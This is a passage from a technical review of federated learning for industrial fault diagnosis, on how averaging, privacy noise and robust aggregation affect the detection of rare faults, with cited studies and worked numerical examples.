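Datta and Imtiaz (*Class-Competence Aggregation*, 2026) measured the effect in a detector of network attacks. They split a public dataset among five simulated sites so that one site had 98.8% of the examples of one attack. With FedAvg, the F1 score for that attack was 0% in all three runs, while a model trained on the pooled data reached 86.7%. They then weighted rare classes more heavily in the loss and gave struggling sites more local training. This raised the average F1 over the five classes from 53% to 71%, but the score for the attack stayed at 0%.

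Their remedy changes how the server combines the output layer. After local training, each site tests its model on data it has held back and reports an F1 score for every class. The server then averages each class's row with its own weights:

weight of a site for a class = the site's F1 on that class / the sum of all sites' F1 on that class

A site that has never seen the class scores zero and gets no weight. The server combines all other layers by data size, as in FedAvg. Weighting by score affects 325 of the model's 1.29 million parameters and raised the F1 for the attack from 0% to 84.8%. The scores take up about 3 kilobytes over the training run, compared with 1.44 gigabytes for the models.

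The test was easier than the 20-plant example because the attack made up 29% of the data at the site that held it. If a plant had 50 fault windows and held back 15% for testing, it would have only seven or eight test windows, so its F1 score would be very noisy. The method also worked less well in a much smaller network, where the F1 reached only 54% until Datta and Imtiaz added FedProx. In an earlier single run, the class-weighted loss and extra training appeared to recover the attack by themselves, with an F1 of 85.65%. Three controlled runs of the same set-up all gave zero, so comparisons based on one run may be misleading.

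Qiu and colleagues weight sites by counts instead of scores in their marine-engine system. A site's weight for a fault's output row is its number of training windows with that fault, divided by the number at all participating sites. If no participating site has the fault, the server keeps the old row. They also weight some parameters by how often a fault appears in a site's data under a particular operating condition.

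Counts need no held-back windows, but they reveal each site's fault record to the server and do not show whether the site's model has learned the fault. Neither rule catches consistently wrong labels, since each site tests its model against its own labels.

With the 15 engine recordings as sites, the system of Qiu and colleagues had an average F1 of 90.5%, against 89.9% for FedProx. Averaged over this split and three artificial ones, its recall was 91.2%, about four points above the next-best method. In one artificial split, FedAdam, a variant of FedAvg with an adaptive server step, had a higher F1 than their system. These figures average over all classes, so they do not show recall on any one fault. Qiu and colleagues removed or simplified six parts of their system to see what each contributed, but they did not test the count-based weighting this way, so the gain may come from something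 else.

Another approach limits the damage during local training. Li and colleagues multiply the scores of missing classes by a factor α between 0 and 1, which shrinks the push on those classes' rows by the same factor. The method adds no communication. Over eight combinations of image dataset and network, with artificially split data, it raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 66.6%. They did not measure recall on rare classes.

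Setting α to 0 would freeze the row completely while the layers before it kept changing, so the row could become outdated. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) warns that a related correction can leave the weights of missing classes too stale, and therefore mixes the correction with ordinary training.

### Sharing class prototypes

A prototype is the average of a network's features over all windows of one class. If sites exchange prototypes, a plant that has never recorded a fault still receives a reference point for it. Only sites that have the fault contribute to its prototype, so healthy data elsewhere cannot dilute it.

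Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling*, use prototypes where most recordings have no labels. Each round has four steps:

1. Each site trains on its labelled windows and on unlabelled ones, for which the model supplies its own guesses as labels. Guesses with low confidence count for less.
2. Each site sends its prototypes to the server.
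3. The server takes a weighted average for each class and blends it with the previous round's prototype, so that the reference points do not jump about.
4. Each site downloads the result and trains its network to place windows near the prototype of their own class and away from the others.

The model's guessed labels have zero weight in the first 30% of rounds, and their weight then rises until 70% of the rounds have passed. This delay matters for rare faults because a model that has not yet learned a fault will label unlabelled windows of that fault as healthy and then train on those wrong labels.

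Dai and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets and recordings of factory motors, splitting each dataset among the sites. With labels on 10% of the data, it was 1.15 to 7.85 percentage points more accurate than competing methods. Their main measure was overall accuracy, which can rise without any improvement on a rare fault. Sharing prototypes takes little communication, since each is a single list of numbers, but it reveals something about a plant's faults to competitors. A prototype from one machine at one load may also poorly represent the same fault on other machines or at other loads.

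In *Balance recovery and collaborative adaptation approach for federated fault diagnosis*, Yang, Lei and colleagues share an average of the sites' whole feature distributions and fill in missing faults with generated data. In tests on groups of different bearings and gearboxes, their method diagnosed faults in other machines more accurately than earlier federated methods.

The common reference can also come from outside the federation. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model-based federated learning for machine fault diagnosis*, use a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data. It turns text into features, and each site trains its own network to match them, so the sites share a target even for a fault that most of them lack. However, a text model cannot supply the fault's vibration signature, so somebody still needs recordings that connect the text to the signature.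 They report better generalisation than other federated methods on three fault datasets under various federated settings, which is encouraging but does not establish higher recall on a rare fault.

### Distillation that protects rare faults

In distillation, one model trains to reproduce another's output probabilities. In the usual federated version, described in *FedCC* (2026), all sites run their models on the same public, unlabelled data and share the probabilities, which the server combines. Each site trains its model to match the combined probabilities and then continues training on its private data. The sites can use different kinds of network because the server never averages their parameters.

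Simple averaging dilutes rare faults here too. If only one of 20 plants has seen a fault, and its model gives a window a 99% probability of that fault while the other 19 models give 1%, the average is 5.9%. Every plant then trains its model towards that figure.

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Relation Knowledge-Guided Federated Model Compression for Rare-Fault Preservation in Motor Fault Diagnosis*, designed a version to prevent this. Each site sends the server its softened output probabilities, its prototypes, two tables of how similar the faults look to its model, and some statistics about each class. The server combines the prototypes and tables with a separate weight for each site and fault, counting only sites that have the fault:

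weight ∝ exp(1.0 × scarcity + 1.0 × reliability − 0.5 × spread)

Scarcity is 1 / ln(e + n), where n is the site's number of windows with the fault. Reliability is high when the model's outputs for the fault are confident, and spread is high when the features of the fault's windows are widely scattered. If reliability and spread are equal at both sites, a site with 20 windows gets about 14% more weight than a site with 200, whereas FedAvg would give the smaller site a tenth of the larger site's weight.

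Zhao and Zhang report recall on a chosen rare fault, which few studies of these methods do. For the first test, they divided the CWRU bearing recordings among three simulated sites. Only one site had the rare fault, a type of outer-race damage, and it had just 20 noisy windows of each condition. The other two had 200 windows of each of the nine remaining conditions. The second test used motor recordings from the HUST dataset, made on another laboratory rig. The sites differed in whether they recorded vibration, sound or both, and the rare fault was a broken rotor bar.

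| Method | Recall, rare bearing fault | Recall, broken rotor bar |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 18% | 35% |
| FedAvg | 34% | 46% |
| FedProx | 46% | 50% |
| Prototypes (FedProto) | 56% | 61% |
| Ordinary distillation (Fed-KD) | 58% | 66% |
| Zhao and Zhang | 80% | 84% |

In the bearing test, replacing the special weights lowered recall from 80% to 68%, more than removing any other part. The method shrinks the final model to 48% of its original parameters, which lowers recall by only two points. Each site's upload is small, but the server still sends the full model to every site in each round.

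The main weakness is that the server trains on labelled windows of its own, five for each condition in the bearing test. If one plant had the only recordings of a fault, it would have to hand some of them over, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Zhao and Zhang say the method can run without labelled windows, but none of the variants they compare does so. Even with the labelled windows, the model missed one in five cases of the rare bearing fault.

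### Worst-site objectives and noisy labels

Instead of weighting sites by data size, a federation can train for its worst-off member. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) traces this idea to agnostic federated learning, which minimises:

the largest value of (λ₁ × loss₁ + λ₂ × loss₂ + …), over all non-negative weights λ that add up to 1

The value is largest when all the weight is on the site with the highest loss. In practice, the sites report their losses, the server raises the weights of those with high losses, and training continues with the new weights. This adds little communication. The method changes only the training objective, so the sites' models still drift apart between averages, and newer versions add a correction for drift. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* combines privacy with another kind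 of worst-case training, which covers a set of possible data distributions instead of a list of sites.

These objectives are meant to improve accuracy at the worst-off site, which may do little for a rare fault. Even if all the weight went to the plant with the 50 fault windows, the fault's share of the objective would rise only from 0.025% to 0.5%, its share at that plant. The plant would also have to use a class-weighted loss with the objective.

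A more serious objection is that the worst site may have bad data. Suppose the shared model gives every window a fault probability of 0.00025 and so misses the fault. The average loss is then about 0.04 at the plant with the fault, but about 0.08 at another plant where technicians have mislabelled 100 healthy windows as faulty. The second plant therefore gets the weight, and the model can reduce the loss there only by learning the wrong labels. Correct data can also mislead the method, because a reading that is normal at one site may be an outlier at another, as *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) points out.

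One way to avoid focusing on a single kind of site is to choose high-loss sites from several groups. In *FedLECC*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Giunta and colleagues (2026) warn that when only a few sites can train in each round, always choosing those with the highest loss can over-specialise the model on one difficult group. Their method groups sites with similar mixes of classes, picks the groups with the highest average loss, and then takes the highest-loss sites within each. In tests on images artificially split between sites, choosing by loss alone did worse than random choice for handwritten digits but better for pictures of clothing. The grouped method had the highest accuracy of the three in all four tests, though some of the differences were within the spread between runs. It could still select a mislabelled site, because wrong labels can raise a site's loss.

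A federation can also choose sites by their mix of classes instead of their loss. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025) starts each round with a random set of sites and adds those that bring the combined mix of classes closest to a target. On the most unevenly split digit data, aiming for equal classes raised FedAvg's F1 from 0.50 to 0.78. When some classes were scarce across the whole federation, as a rare fault would be, aiming for the federation's real mix worked better. With 20 plants, it is simpler to have all of them train in every round, so that the one with the fault always takes part.

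Other approaches change the objective. One penalises site weights that move far from their starting values, which limits the influence of any one site. Another assumes that a certain fraction of the data is corrupt and leaves it out of the worst case, but this rule can't distinguish mislabelled windows from rare faults, since both are few and have a high loss. To tell them apart, the server could request that someone at the plant check 50 or 100 windows by hand whenever a site's weight climbs.

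### Personal layers and groups of similar machines

Some of the drift reflects real differences between machines, so forcing all sites to use one model may be a mistake. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Multi-task Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery*, studied 13 pumps in three factories. The pumps differed in type and size, and none had experienced all four kinds of fault.

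To group the pumps without sharing recordings, each factory clustered its own pumps by vibration measurements from healthy operation and sent only the cluster centres to the server, which combined them. This produced two groups, one of 45 and 90 kW pumps and one of 280 kW pumps. The factories then trained the early layers of a network together, using data from all the pumps, while each group had its own diagnosis layers.

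To speed up the models that were behind, Guo and colleagues had the server weight each model in proportion to 1/F1², so a model with an F1 of 0.3 counted nine times as much as one with 0.9. Their rule is open to the same objection as worst-site objectives, since wrong labels also lower F1. Datta and Imtiaz give more weight to models that are doing well, because they want to keep a class's row from the site that has learned it.

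The table gives average F1 scores by how common a fault was in a pump's data. The last two columns are for a separate model for each group and for a model with shared early layers and separate diagnosis layers.

| Share of faulty samples | Cases | Each pump alone | FedAvg | Model per group | Shared early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 5–15% | 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
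| 15–30% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 30–50% | 5 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Over 50% | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Federation helped most where faults were rarest, but one pump accounts for most of that gain. The F1 score for its bearing fault, which appears in 2.3% of its samples, rose from 0.05 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues' own method reached 100% recall for several of the rare faults, but its precision for one pump's imbalance was only 39%, so about three in five of those alarms were false. There were few faulty samples, about 12 for the rarest fault. The training and test samples also came from the same pumps, so the results may not carry over to the next occurrence of a fault.

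### When a site does better alone

A site with enough examples of its own faults may gain nothing from federation, because data from other sites adds little and averaging mixes in models from machines that behave differently. Above a fault share of about 15%, a pump's own model usually did as well as the federated ones or better. For one pump's bearing fault, which made up 12.3% of its samples, F1 fell from 0.89 with the pump's own model to 0.69 with the shared early layers.

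A shared model also has a harder task than a local one because it must tell more faults apart. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier on 100 classes and others on subsets of 10 to 80, using the same examples of each class. The 100-class model was less accurate on each subset than the model trained only on that subset, and the gap grew as the subset shrank. The researchers also found that a newly downloaded shared model could perform worse on a site's data than the version the site had adapted in the previous round. To address this, they have each site keep a running average of its adapted models and use it to guide training in the next round.

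A plant can compare its own model with the shared one on held-back recordings, but only for faults it has already had. Its own model may score higher on those faults and still be unable to identify one recorded only at other plants. The plant could run both models, using its own for familiar faults and the shared one for the rest. It would then have to set the two models' alarm thresholds together, because the second model adds false alarms.

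## Privacy noise and outlier filters

Some of the methods that protect rare faults during averaging, such as weighting sites by their fault counts, reveal to the server which faults a plant has had. Model parameters alone also reveal much of this, so a plant may want more protection than it gets from keeping its recordings on site. The other members may want protection against a plant whose updates are faulty or malicious. The usual safeguards for both purposes limit the influence of unusual data, which includes data from rare faults.

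### What an update reveals

In the federation that Hernandez and colleagues describe, the equipment maker owns the server. They worry that the maker, or an eavesdropper, could learn from updates that a customer runs its machines in a sensitive regime or has an unusually high failure rate.

The output layer makes such inferences easy, because local training only pushes a missing fault's row of weights away from the plant's own windows. If the network's features are never negative, no weight in that row rises. *Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) used this to identify the classes that a site lacks, and was right every time on five image datasets. The server can also estimate the shares of the remaining classes if it has a few labelled examples, sometimes only two per class. When a site had all the classes, the error in every share stayed below five percentage points. The site can't notice the attack,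 because it only reads updates that the site sends anyway.

Updates can leak recordings too. *TS-Inverse* (2025) reconstructs energy readings from the gradients of a forecasting model. But *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) points out that one method of inferring labels works only on the gradient of a single example, whereas real sites train on many. *Decaf* doesn't have this limitation, as it infers the make-up of a site's whole dataset.

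### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what training releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

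Neural networks usually meet this limit through a modified form of gradient descent. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out the steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient, the change to the model that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record.
2. Clip the gradients by shortening any that exceed a length limit to exactly that limit.
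3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every parameter's total. The noise is proportional to the length limit.
4. Divide by the batch size, update the model and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping caps what one record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

### Why rare faults suffer

The definition itself limits what a private model can learn from a few records. Suppose a model trained without any record of a fault would flag a certain faulty window with probability 0.001, about as often as it raises a false alarm on a healthy one. Adding one fault record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. Adding k records one after another can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0:

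| Fault records | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of flagging the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | No useful limit |

No training method can beat these limits, whatever weighting it uses. The result for five records depends on the starting chance, and if that were 1%, there would be no useful limit in this case either.

Practical methods are less accurate than the theoretical limits allow. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier on handwritten digits after reducing the number of images of the digit 8 to 500, about a twelfth of the number for other digits. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With ε = 6.2, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. With only 50 images of the 8, the model did not learn the digit at any ε below 10, although the definition of differential privacy would have permitted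 it.

The damage came from combining clipping and noise, since either one alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%. A rare class is still poorly learned when the model has nearly learned the others, so its gradients are long. In a run without clipping or noise, the average gradient for the 8s started at a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth and one of length 3 to a third. Each batch of 256 images also had only two or three 8s to counter the noise.

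*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that on two census datasets, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy, so group size isn't the only factor. Privacy noise may therefore reduce accuracy less on a fault with a simple, strong signature than on an equally rare but subtle one.

The standard corrections for imbalance also work less well under differential privacy. If a site releases the average of a measurement that lies between −R and R, replacing one of n records moves that average by at most 2R/n, so the noise must be proportional to 2R/(n × ε). With 50 fault windows and 10,000 healthy ones, the fault average needs 200 times as much noise as the healthy one. In *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple classifier built from two such averages.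 Its error from privacy grows in proportion to the imbalance, while its ordinary sampling error grows only with the square root of the imbalance.

Copying the fault windows doesn't get around this, because each original record then counts many times. Copying 50 fault windows until they match 9,950 healthy ones in number multiplies ε by 199. SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples by interpolation, can be worse. With 25 measurements per record and one synthetic example for each real one, it raises a nominal ε of 1 to 213.

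Class weights use no extra privacy budget if the site applies them before clipping. But if a fault's gradient already exceeds the clipping limit, a larger weight doesn't increase its length after clipping. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on eight small datasets and found that class-weighted logistic regression had the best average rank for recall, while a class-weighted neural network had the worst. On the seven other measures, the best results came from generating a balanced synthetic dataset under differential privacy and training an ordinary classifier on it. This method works only when each record has few measurements (the datasets had 6 to 32), so it might suit a pump summarised in a dozen numbers but not raw vibration data.

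Other work adjusts the clipping. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) varies the clipping and noise with the share of falls in each batch. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that limits that adapt during training can shrink towards zero, and sets a minimum for them. Evidence that a better limit is enough is mixed, since *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) found about the same trends with a limit ten times as large. Whatever the method, engineers need to check recall for each fault, because strong privacy can make a model nearly always predict the most common class, according to *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026).

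### Protecting a record or a whole site

How much the table's limits matter depends on what counts as a record. A water increase in an oil well may fill thousands of windows. If the guarantee covers single windows, the fault has thousands of records and the limits don't matter, but the event as a whole gets little protection. If it covers whole events, the four water increases that Petrobras recorded are four records, and a starting chance of 0.1% can rise to at most 5.5% at ε = 1.

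A federation can also protect a whole site, making it hard to tell from the model whether the site took part. In DP-FedAvg, a method for this described by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the server clips each site's entire update and adds noise to the sum. The method was designed for large numbers of participants. With 20 plants, it rules out the transfer that federated learning is meant to provide. If only one plant has recorded a fault, its entire history counts as one record. At ε = 1, including that plant can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of about 2.7, whether it has one window of fault data or 50,000.

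Even with many participants, a private model learns uncommon patterns less well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a next-word prediction model on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 taking part in each round. The private model tended to predict the most popular words. They attribute this to clipping, which shortens the updates from complex texts more because those updates are larger.

### A private and robust fault classifier

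Hernandez and colleagues (October 2026) protect individual records but don't try to hide whether a site takes part. Their method also allows for noisy sensors and wrong labels. Their linear model scores each condition with a weighted sum of a machine's features. The loss is zero when the correct condition's score exceeds every other score by at least 1, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

Instead of trusting its recordings exactly, each site considers every distribution of data close to them. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness as the smallest average cost of turning one set of data into another. Moving a recording's features costs the distance moved, and changing its label costs a fixed amount κ. Training then minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a distance r. This worst case has a simpler equivalent, which each site can compute:

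r × λ + average over recordings of max(loss with the recorded label, largest loss with another label − κ × λ)

λ must be at least as large as the model's maximum sensitivity to small changes in the features, so a more sensitive model gets a larger penalty. The federation's set of plausible distributions consists of weighted mixtures of the sites' own distributions.

Each round of the private version has three steps:

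1. Each site takes one step on a simplified version of this objective, staying close to its previous model and the shared one.
2. It adds random noise to its weights and to λ, sends the noisy weights to the server, and keeps λ.
3. The server averages the weights, with a correction for earlier disagreements between the sites and the shared model, and sends the result back.

Each site adds its own privacy noise, so it doesn't have to trust the server. The noise needed is inversely proportional to the site's number of records, so a site with half as many records needs twice as much.

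The industrial test used 2,000 runs from a physics-based simulator of a pump. Of these, 750 were healthy, 418 had a leaking cylinder, 418 had a blocked inlet and 414 had extra bearing friction. The researchers divided 1,600 of the runs among four sites for training. Each site had all four conditions, but most of its runs came from one condition. The researchers also added noise to the 13 features, flipped 15% of the training labels and shifted five of the features in the test data.

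The paper compares the method with private gradient descent and with a private version of ordinary average-loss training. The privacy loss accumulates over 150 rounds, and the totals in this table come from its formula with δ = 0.00001.

| ε per round | Total ε | Share of runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | All private models did poorly and varied widely between repetitions |
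| 0.05 | 0.61 | Robust method clearly ahead |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | Robust method clearly ahead |
| 0.15 | 1.9 | Robust method ahead by less |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | Robust method and private gradient descent close to the non-private model |

Ordinary private training stopped improving early. The robust method also coped better with a stricter δ than gradient descent did.

Results on public datasets unrelated to industry were less favourable. With 10% of the training labels flipped and a total ε of about 3.7, the F1 scores, averaged over classes, were:

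| Dataset | Pooled data, no privacy | Robust private | Ordinary private | Private gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 0.905 | 0.505 | 0.527 | 0.599 |
| Iris | 0.919 | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| Penguins | 0.996 | 0.689 | 0.774 | 0.637 |
| Seeds | 0.969 | 0.733 | 0.620 | 0.690 |

The robust method also came first on a fifth dataset, Wine. It was last on Dermatology and second on Penguins, and its lead on Iris was far smaller than the spread between repetitions. Privacy reduced every method's performance much more than the choice of method improved it, because each site had only a few dozen records. The stated ε covers only the training rounds, not the cross-validation used to choose the settings on the same data.

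None of this tests rare faults. More than 60% of the pump runs were faulty, and the pump results average over all runs. The robustness might even make a rare fault harder to detect. In the pump test, r was 0.1 and κ was 0.5, so the plausible distributions included any in which up to 20% of a site's labels were wrong. That suits data with 15% flipped labels, but if a fault makes up 0.5% of a site's windows, they also include ones in which every label of that fault is wrong.

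In one side experiment without privacy noise, Hernandez and colleagues did use training data in which healthy examples outnumbered each fault. They compared their model, which learns all conditions together, with separate detectors for each condition. When two faults had moderately similar signatures, recall on the harder one was 74% for the joint model and 38% for the separate detectors.

### Filters that discard the odd site out

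Privacy noise doesn't protect the shared model from bad updates. A site may send them because it has a broken sensor, wrong labels or an employee who wants to sabotage the model, and researchers call all such sites "Byzantine". Robust aggregation replaces the average of the sites' updates with a rule that limits how far one extreme update can move the model.

Suppose only one of ten sites has recorded a fault. The other nine have no examples of it, so their local training can only push the fault's output row away from their data. For one weight in that row, the proposed changes from these nine sites are −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.6. The proposed change from the site that recorded the fault is +6.

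| Rule | Combined change |
|---|---|
| Average | +0.24 |
| Median (the middle value, for each weight separately) | −0.4 |
| Trimmed mean (the average without the highest and lowest) | −0.38 |
| Krum (the update nearest to its closest neighbours) | −0.4 |

Only the average moves the weight in the direction that detects the fault. The median is designed to ignore extreme values, so it would be the same if the tenth site had proposed +600. It would also be the same if that site had not taken part. Krum scores each site by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With seven neighbours, a site proposing −0.4 scores 0.08 and the tenth site scores 283.

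As with worst-site objectives, the server can't distinguish a rare fault from mislabelled healthy windows. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical filters can remove honest participants whose data are statistically rare. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which develops such a filter, acknowledges the same risk.

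The filters can also miss a careful attacker. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep each update within the normal range, so distance-based rules accept them. A small federation may also have too few honest sites for these rules, which need a minimum number of honest neighbours according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of a few collaborating hospitals. If the rule also weights sites by their data, protection depends on data shares instead of the number of sites. A plant with more than half the data could then determine a weighted median alone.

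### Mixing updates before filtering

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before filtering them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) puts the sites into random groups, averages the updates within each group and applies the filter to the averages, so that no subset of the data is always ignored.

In the ten-site example, taking the median of group averages still filters out the fault when sites are in groups of two. The tenth site's group averages between 2.7 and 2.9, but the other four groups average between −0.6 and −0.2, so the median is negative. Groups of three or four also filter out the fault. With two groups of five, the median is halfway between the two group averages, which equals the plain average of all ten sites, +0.24. The fault is kept only in this last case, where a malicious site could move the result by any amount.

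Grouping also spreads the influence of bad sites, since one bad member spoils its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that random groups can't guarantee more similar updates in every round. It proposes replacing each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, which works better in its experiments. In the example, if each site averages its own update with its eight nearest, the tenth site's proposal falls from 6 to 0.33. The other nine become −0.4, so the median stays at −0.4. Both grouping and nearest-neighbour averaging can also lower the number of bad sites that a rule withstands, as *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes.

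Another approach is to give the server some trusted data. *FUSE* (2026) applies this to a form of federated learning that amplifies the updates of sites with high losses, much as worst-site objectives do. The server uses a small trusted set of labelled examples to check whether an update looks like a mixture of the directions that known classes would produce. The method rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest high-loss updates, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. For a rare fault, the trusted set would presumably need recordings that only one plant may have.

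### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original approach, in which each pair of sites agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose sites A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and −1. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share −4, and B and C share 7. The sites send:

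A: 2 + 10 − 4 = 8
B: 3 − 10 + 7 = 0
C: −1 + 4 − 7 = −4

The sum is 4, the same as for the real updates, because the masks cancel. A real system draws the masks from a large range so that each message looks random.

With secure aggregation, the rare fault keeps its full contribution to the sum, and the server can't see which plant supplied it. Secure aggregation can also reduce the privacy noise. If ten sites each add noise and the server sees only the total, each site needs about a third as much noise as it would if the server saw its update separately, provided the others add theirs. However, *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that a server can still learn about individual participants by comparing sums from rounds with different participants.

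Secure aggregation also prevents the server from filtering outliers, because a median or a nearest-neighbour rule needs the separate updates. Limits on the size of each update are easier to enforce. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes range proofs, which let a site prove that its hidden update stays within a limit. The limit bounds the harm a malicious site can do, but in the ten-site example a limit of 1 would cut the tenth site's proposal from 6 to 1, and the average would fall to −0.26.

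Schemes that combine privacy with outlier filtering give up part of one protection to get the other. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) uses secure averaging within random groups and then filters the group averages. The server receives only the averages, but grouping affects rare faults the same way as it does without secure averaging. *DP2Guard* (2025), designed for industrial devices, divides the work between two servers and assumes that they don't collude. Competing manufacturers would have to find two operators they all trust not to do so.

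*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) builds on FLTrust, a method in which the server compares each site's update with one it computes from its own trusted data. If those data don't include the rare fault, the server's update pushes the fault's output row down, and the server may give little weight to a site whose update pushes it up.

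## Using simulated faults inside a federation

A server that checks updates against its own trusted data can't verify what they have learned about a fault missing from those data. Simulated recordings could supply the missing examples, because they belong to no plant and every member of a federation can use them. Sites could also train on these recordings or fit the simulator together.

Engineers have only recently begun to combine simulation with federated learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (Thelen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 230 papers and found that federated learning was not yet widely used with digital twins. Combinations have appeared since, but few concern machine faults. *A Digital Twin model for predicting wind turbine performance using federated learning* (Erturk, Al-Dubai and colleagues) predicts how turbines perform rather than how they fail.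 *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (2025) assembles one twin from partial twins and presents this as the first framework of its kind.

### Sites simulate the faults they lack

In the simplest arrangement, each plant fills the holes in its own records:

1. The sites agree on a list of faults and a simulator, which the equipment maker might supply.
2. Each site calibrates the simulator to its own machines, using its healthy recordings.
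3. Each site simulates the faults it has never had, along with healthy runs from the same simulator, so that the model can't simply learn to recognise simulated data.
4. Each site trains the shared model on its real and simulated windows and uploads the result.
5. The server combines the uploads as usual.

Adding simulated faults to a plant's training data should stop local training from erasing the model's ability to detect a fault missing from the plant's own data. In the one-number vibration model, 1,000 training steps on healthy windows alone cut the predicted fault probability for a faulty window from 99% to 1%. If the plant adds an equal number of simulated fault windows at the right vibration level, the probability can't fall below about 98%, because the training loss now includes the fault.

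There seems to be no published test, on real faults, of a federation that trains on simulated ones. The nearest work, *Digital twin-driven source-free adaptation diagnosis for rolling element bearing under data privacy* (2025), does not use federation. It trains a bearing model on a digital twin's data, then adapts it to unlabelled measurements without further access to the twin. An equipment maker could send customers such a model without sharing the twin. Adapting the model would still risk false alarms, because the unlabelled data would come mostly from healthy machines.

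Many federated studies use simulated faults as a stand-in for real data. Hernandez and colleagues divided pump runs among four sites, using a simulator with ten severity levels per fault. They used levels 5 and 6 for the leak, 3 and 4 for the blocked inlet and 7 to 9 for bearing friction, and never more than one fault at a time. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives each of four sites 50 engines from NASA's simulated turbofan data. Two sites have only compressor degradation, and the other two also have fan degradation. Such studies can show how a federation performs when some sites lack a fault, but not how a sim-to-real gap affects it, because the training and test runs come from the same simulator.

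### Merging a twin's model with the sites' models

*Digital Twin-Driven Communication-Efficient Federated Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT* (Belay, Rasheed and Salvo Rossi, 2026) is the newest study to train on both real and simulated data. Its main dataset has 5,152 real samples from a small four-station production line and 4,867 from the line's digital twin. The anomalies are the effects of a cyberattack that slowed the line's response. The researchers split the real data among 20 virtual sites, trained a model on the twin's data, and tried five ways of combining that model with the sites' models. Training stopped at 80% accuracy or after 100 rounds.

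| Method | Use of the twin | Rounds to 80% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic weight adaptation | Server alternates between the sites' average and the twin's model | 33 | 80.3% |
| Parameter fusion | Server blends the twin's model with the sites' models | 41 | 80.2% |
| Layer exchange | Early layers come from the twin's model, later ones from the sites | 48 | 80.0% |
| Meta-learning | Server takes a training step on twin data after each average | 87 | 80.1% |
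| FedAvg | None | Not reached | 76.7% |
| Distillation | Sites learn only from labels that the twin's model supplies | Not reached | 66.5% |

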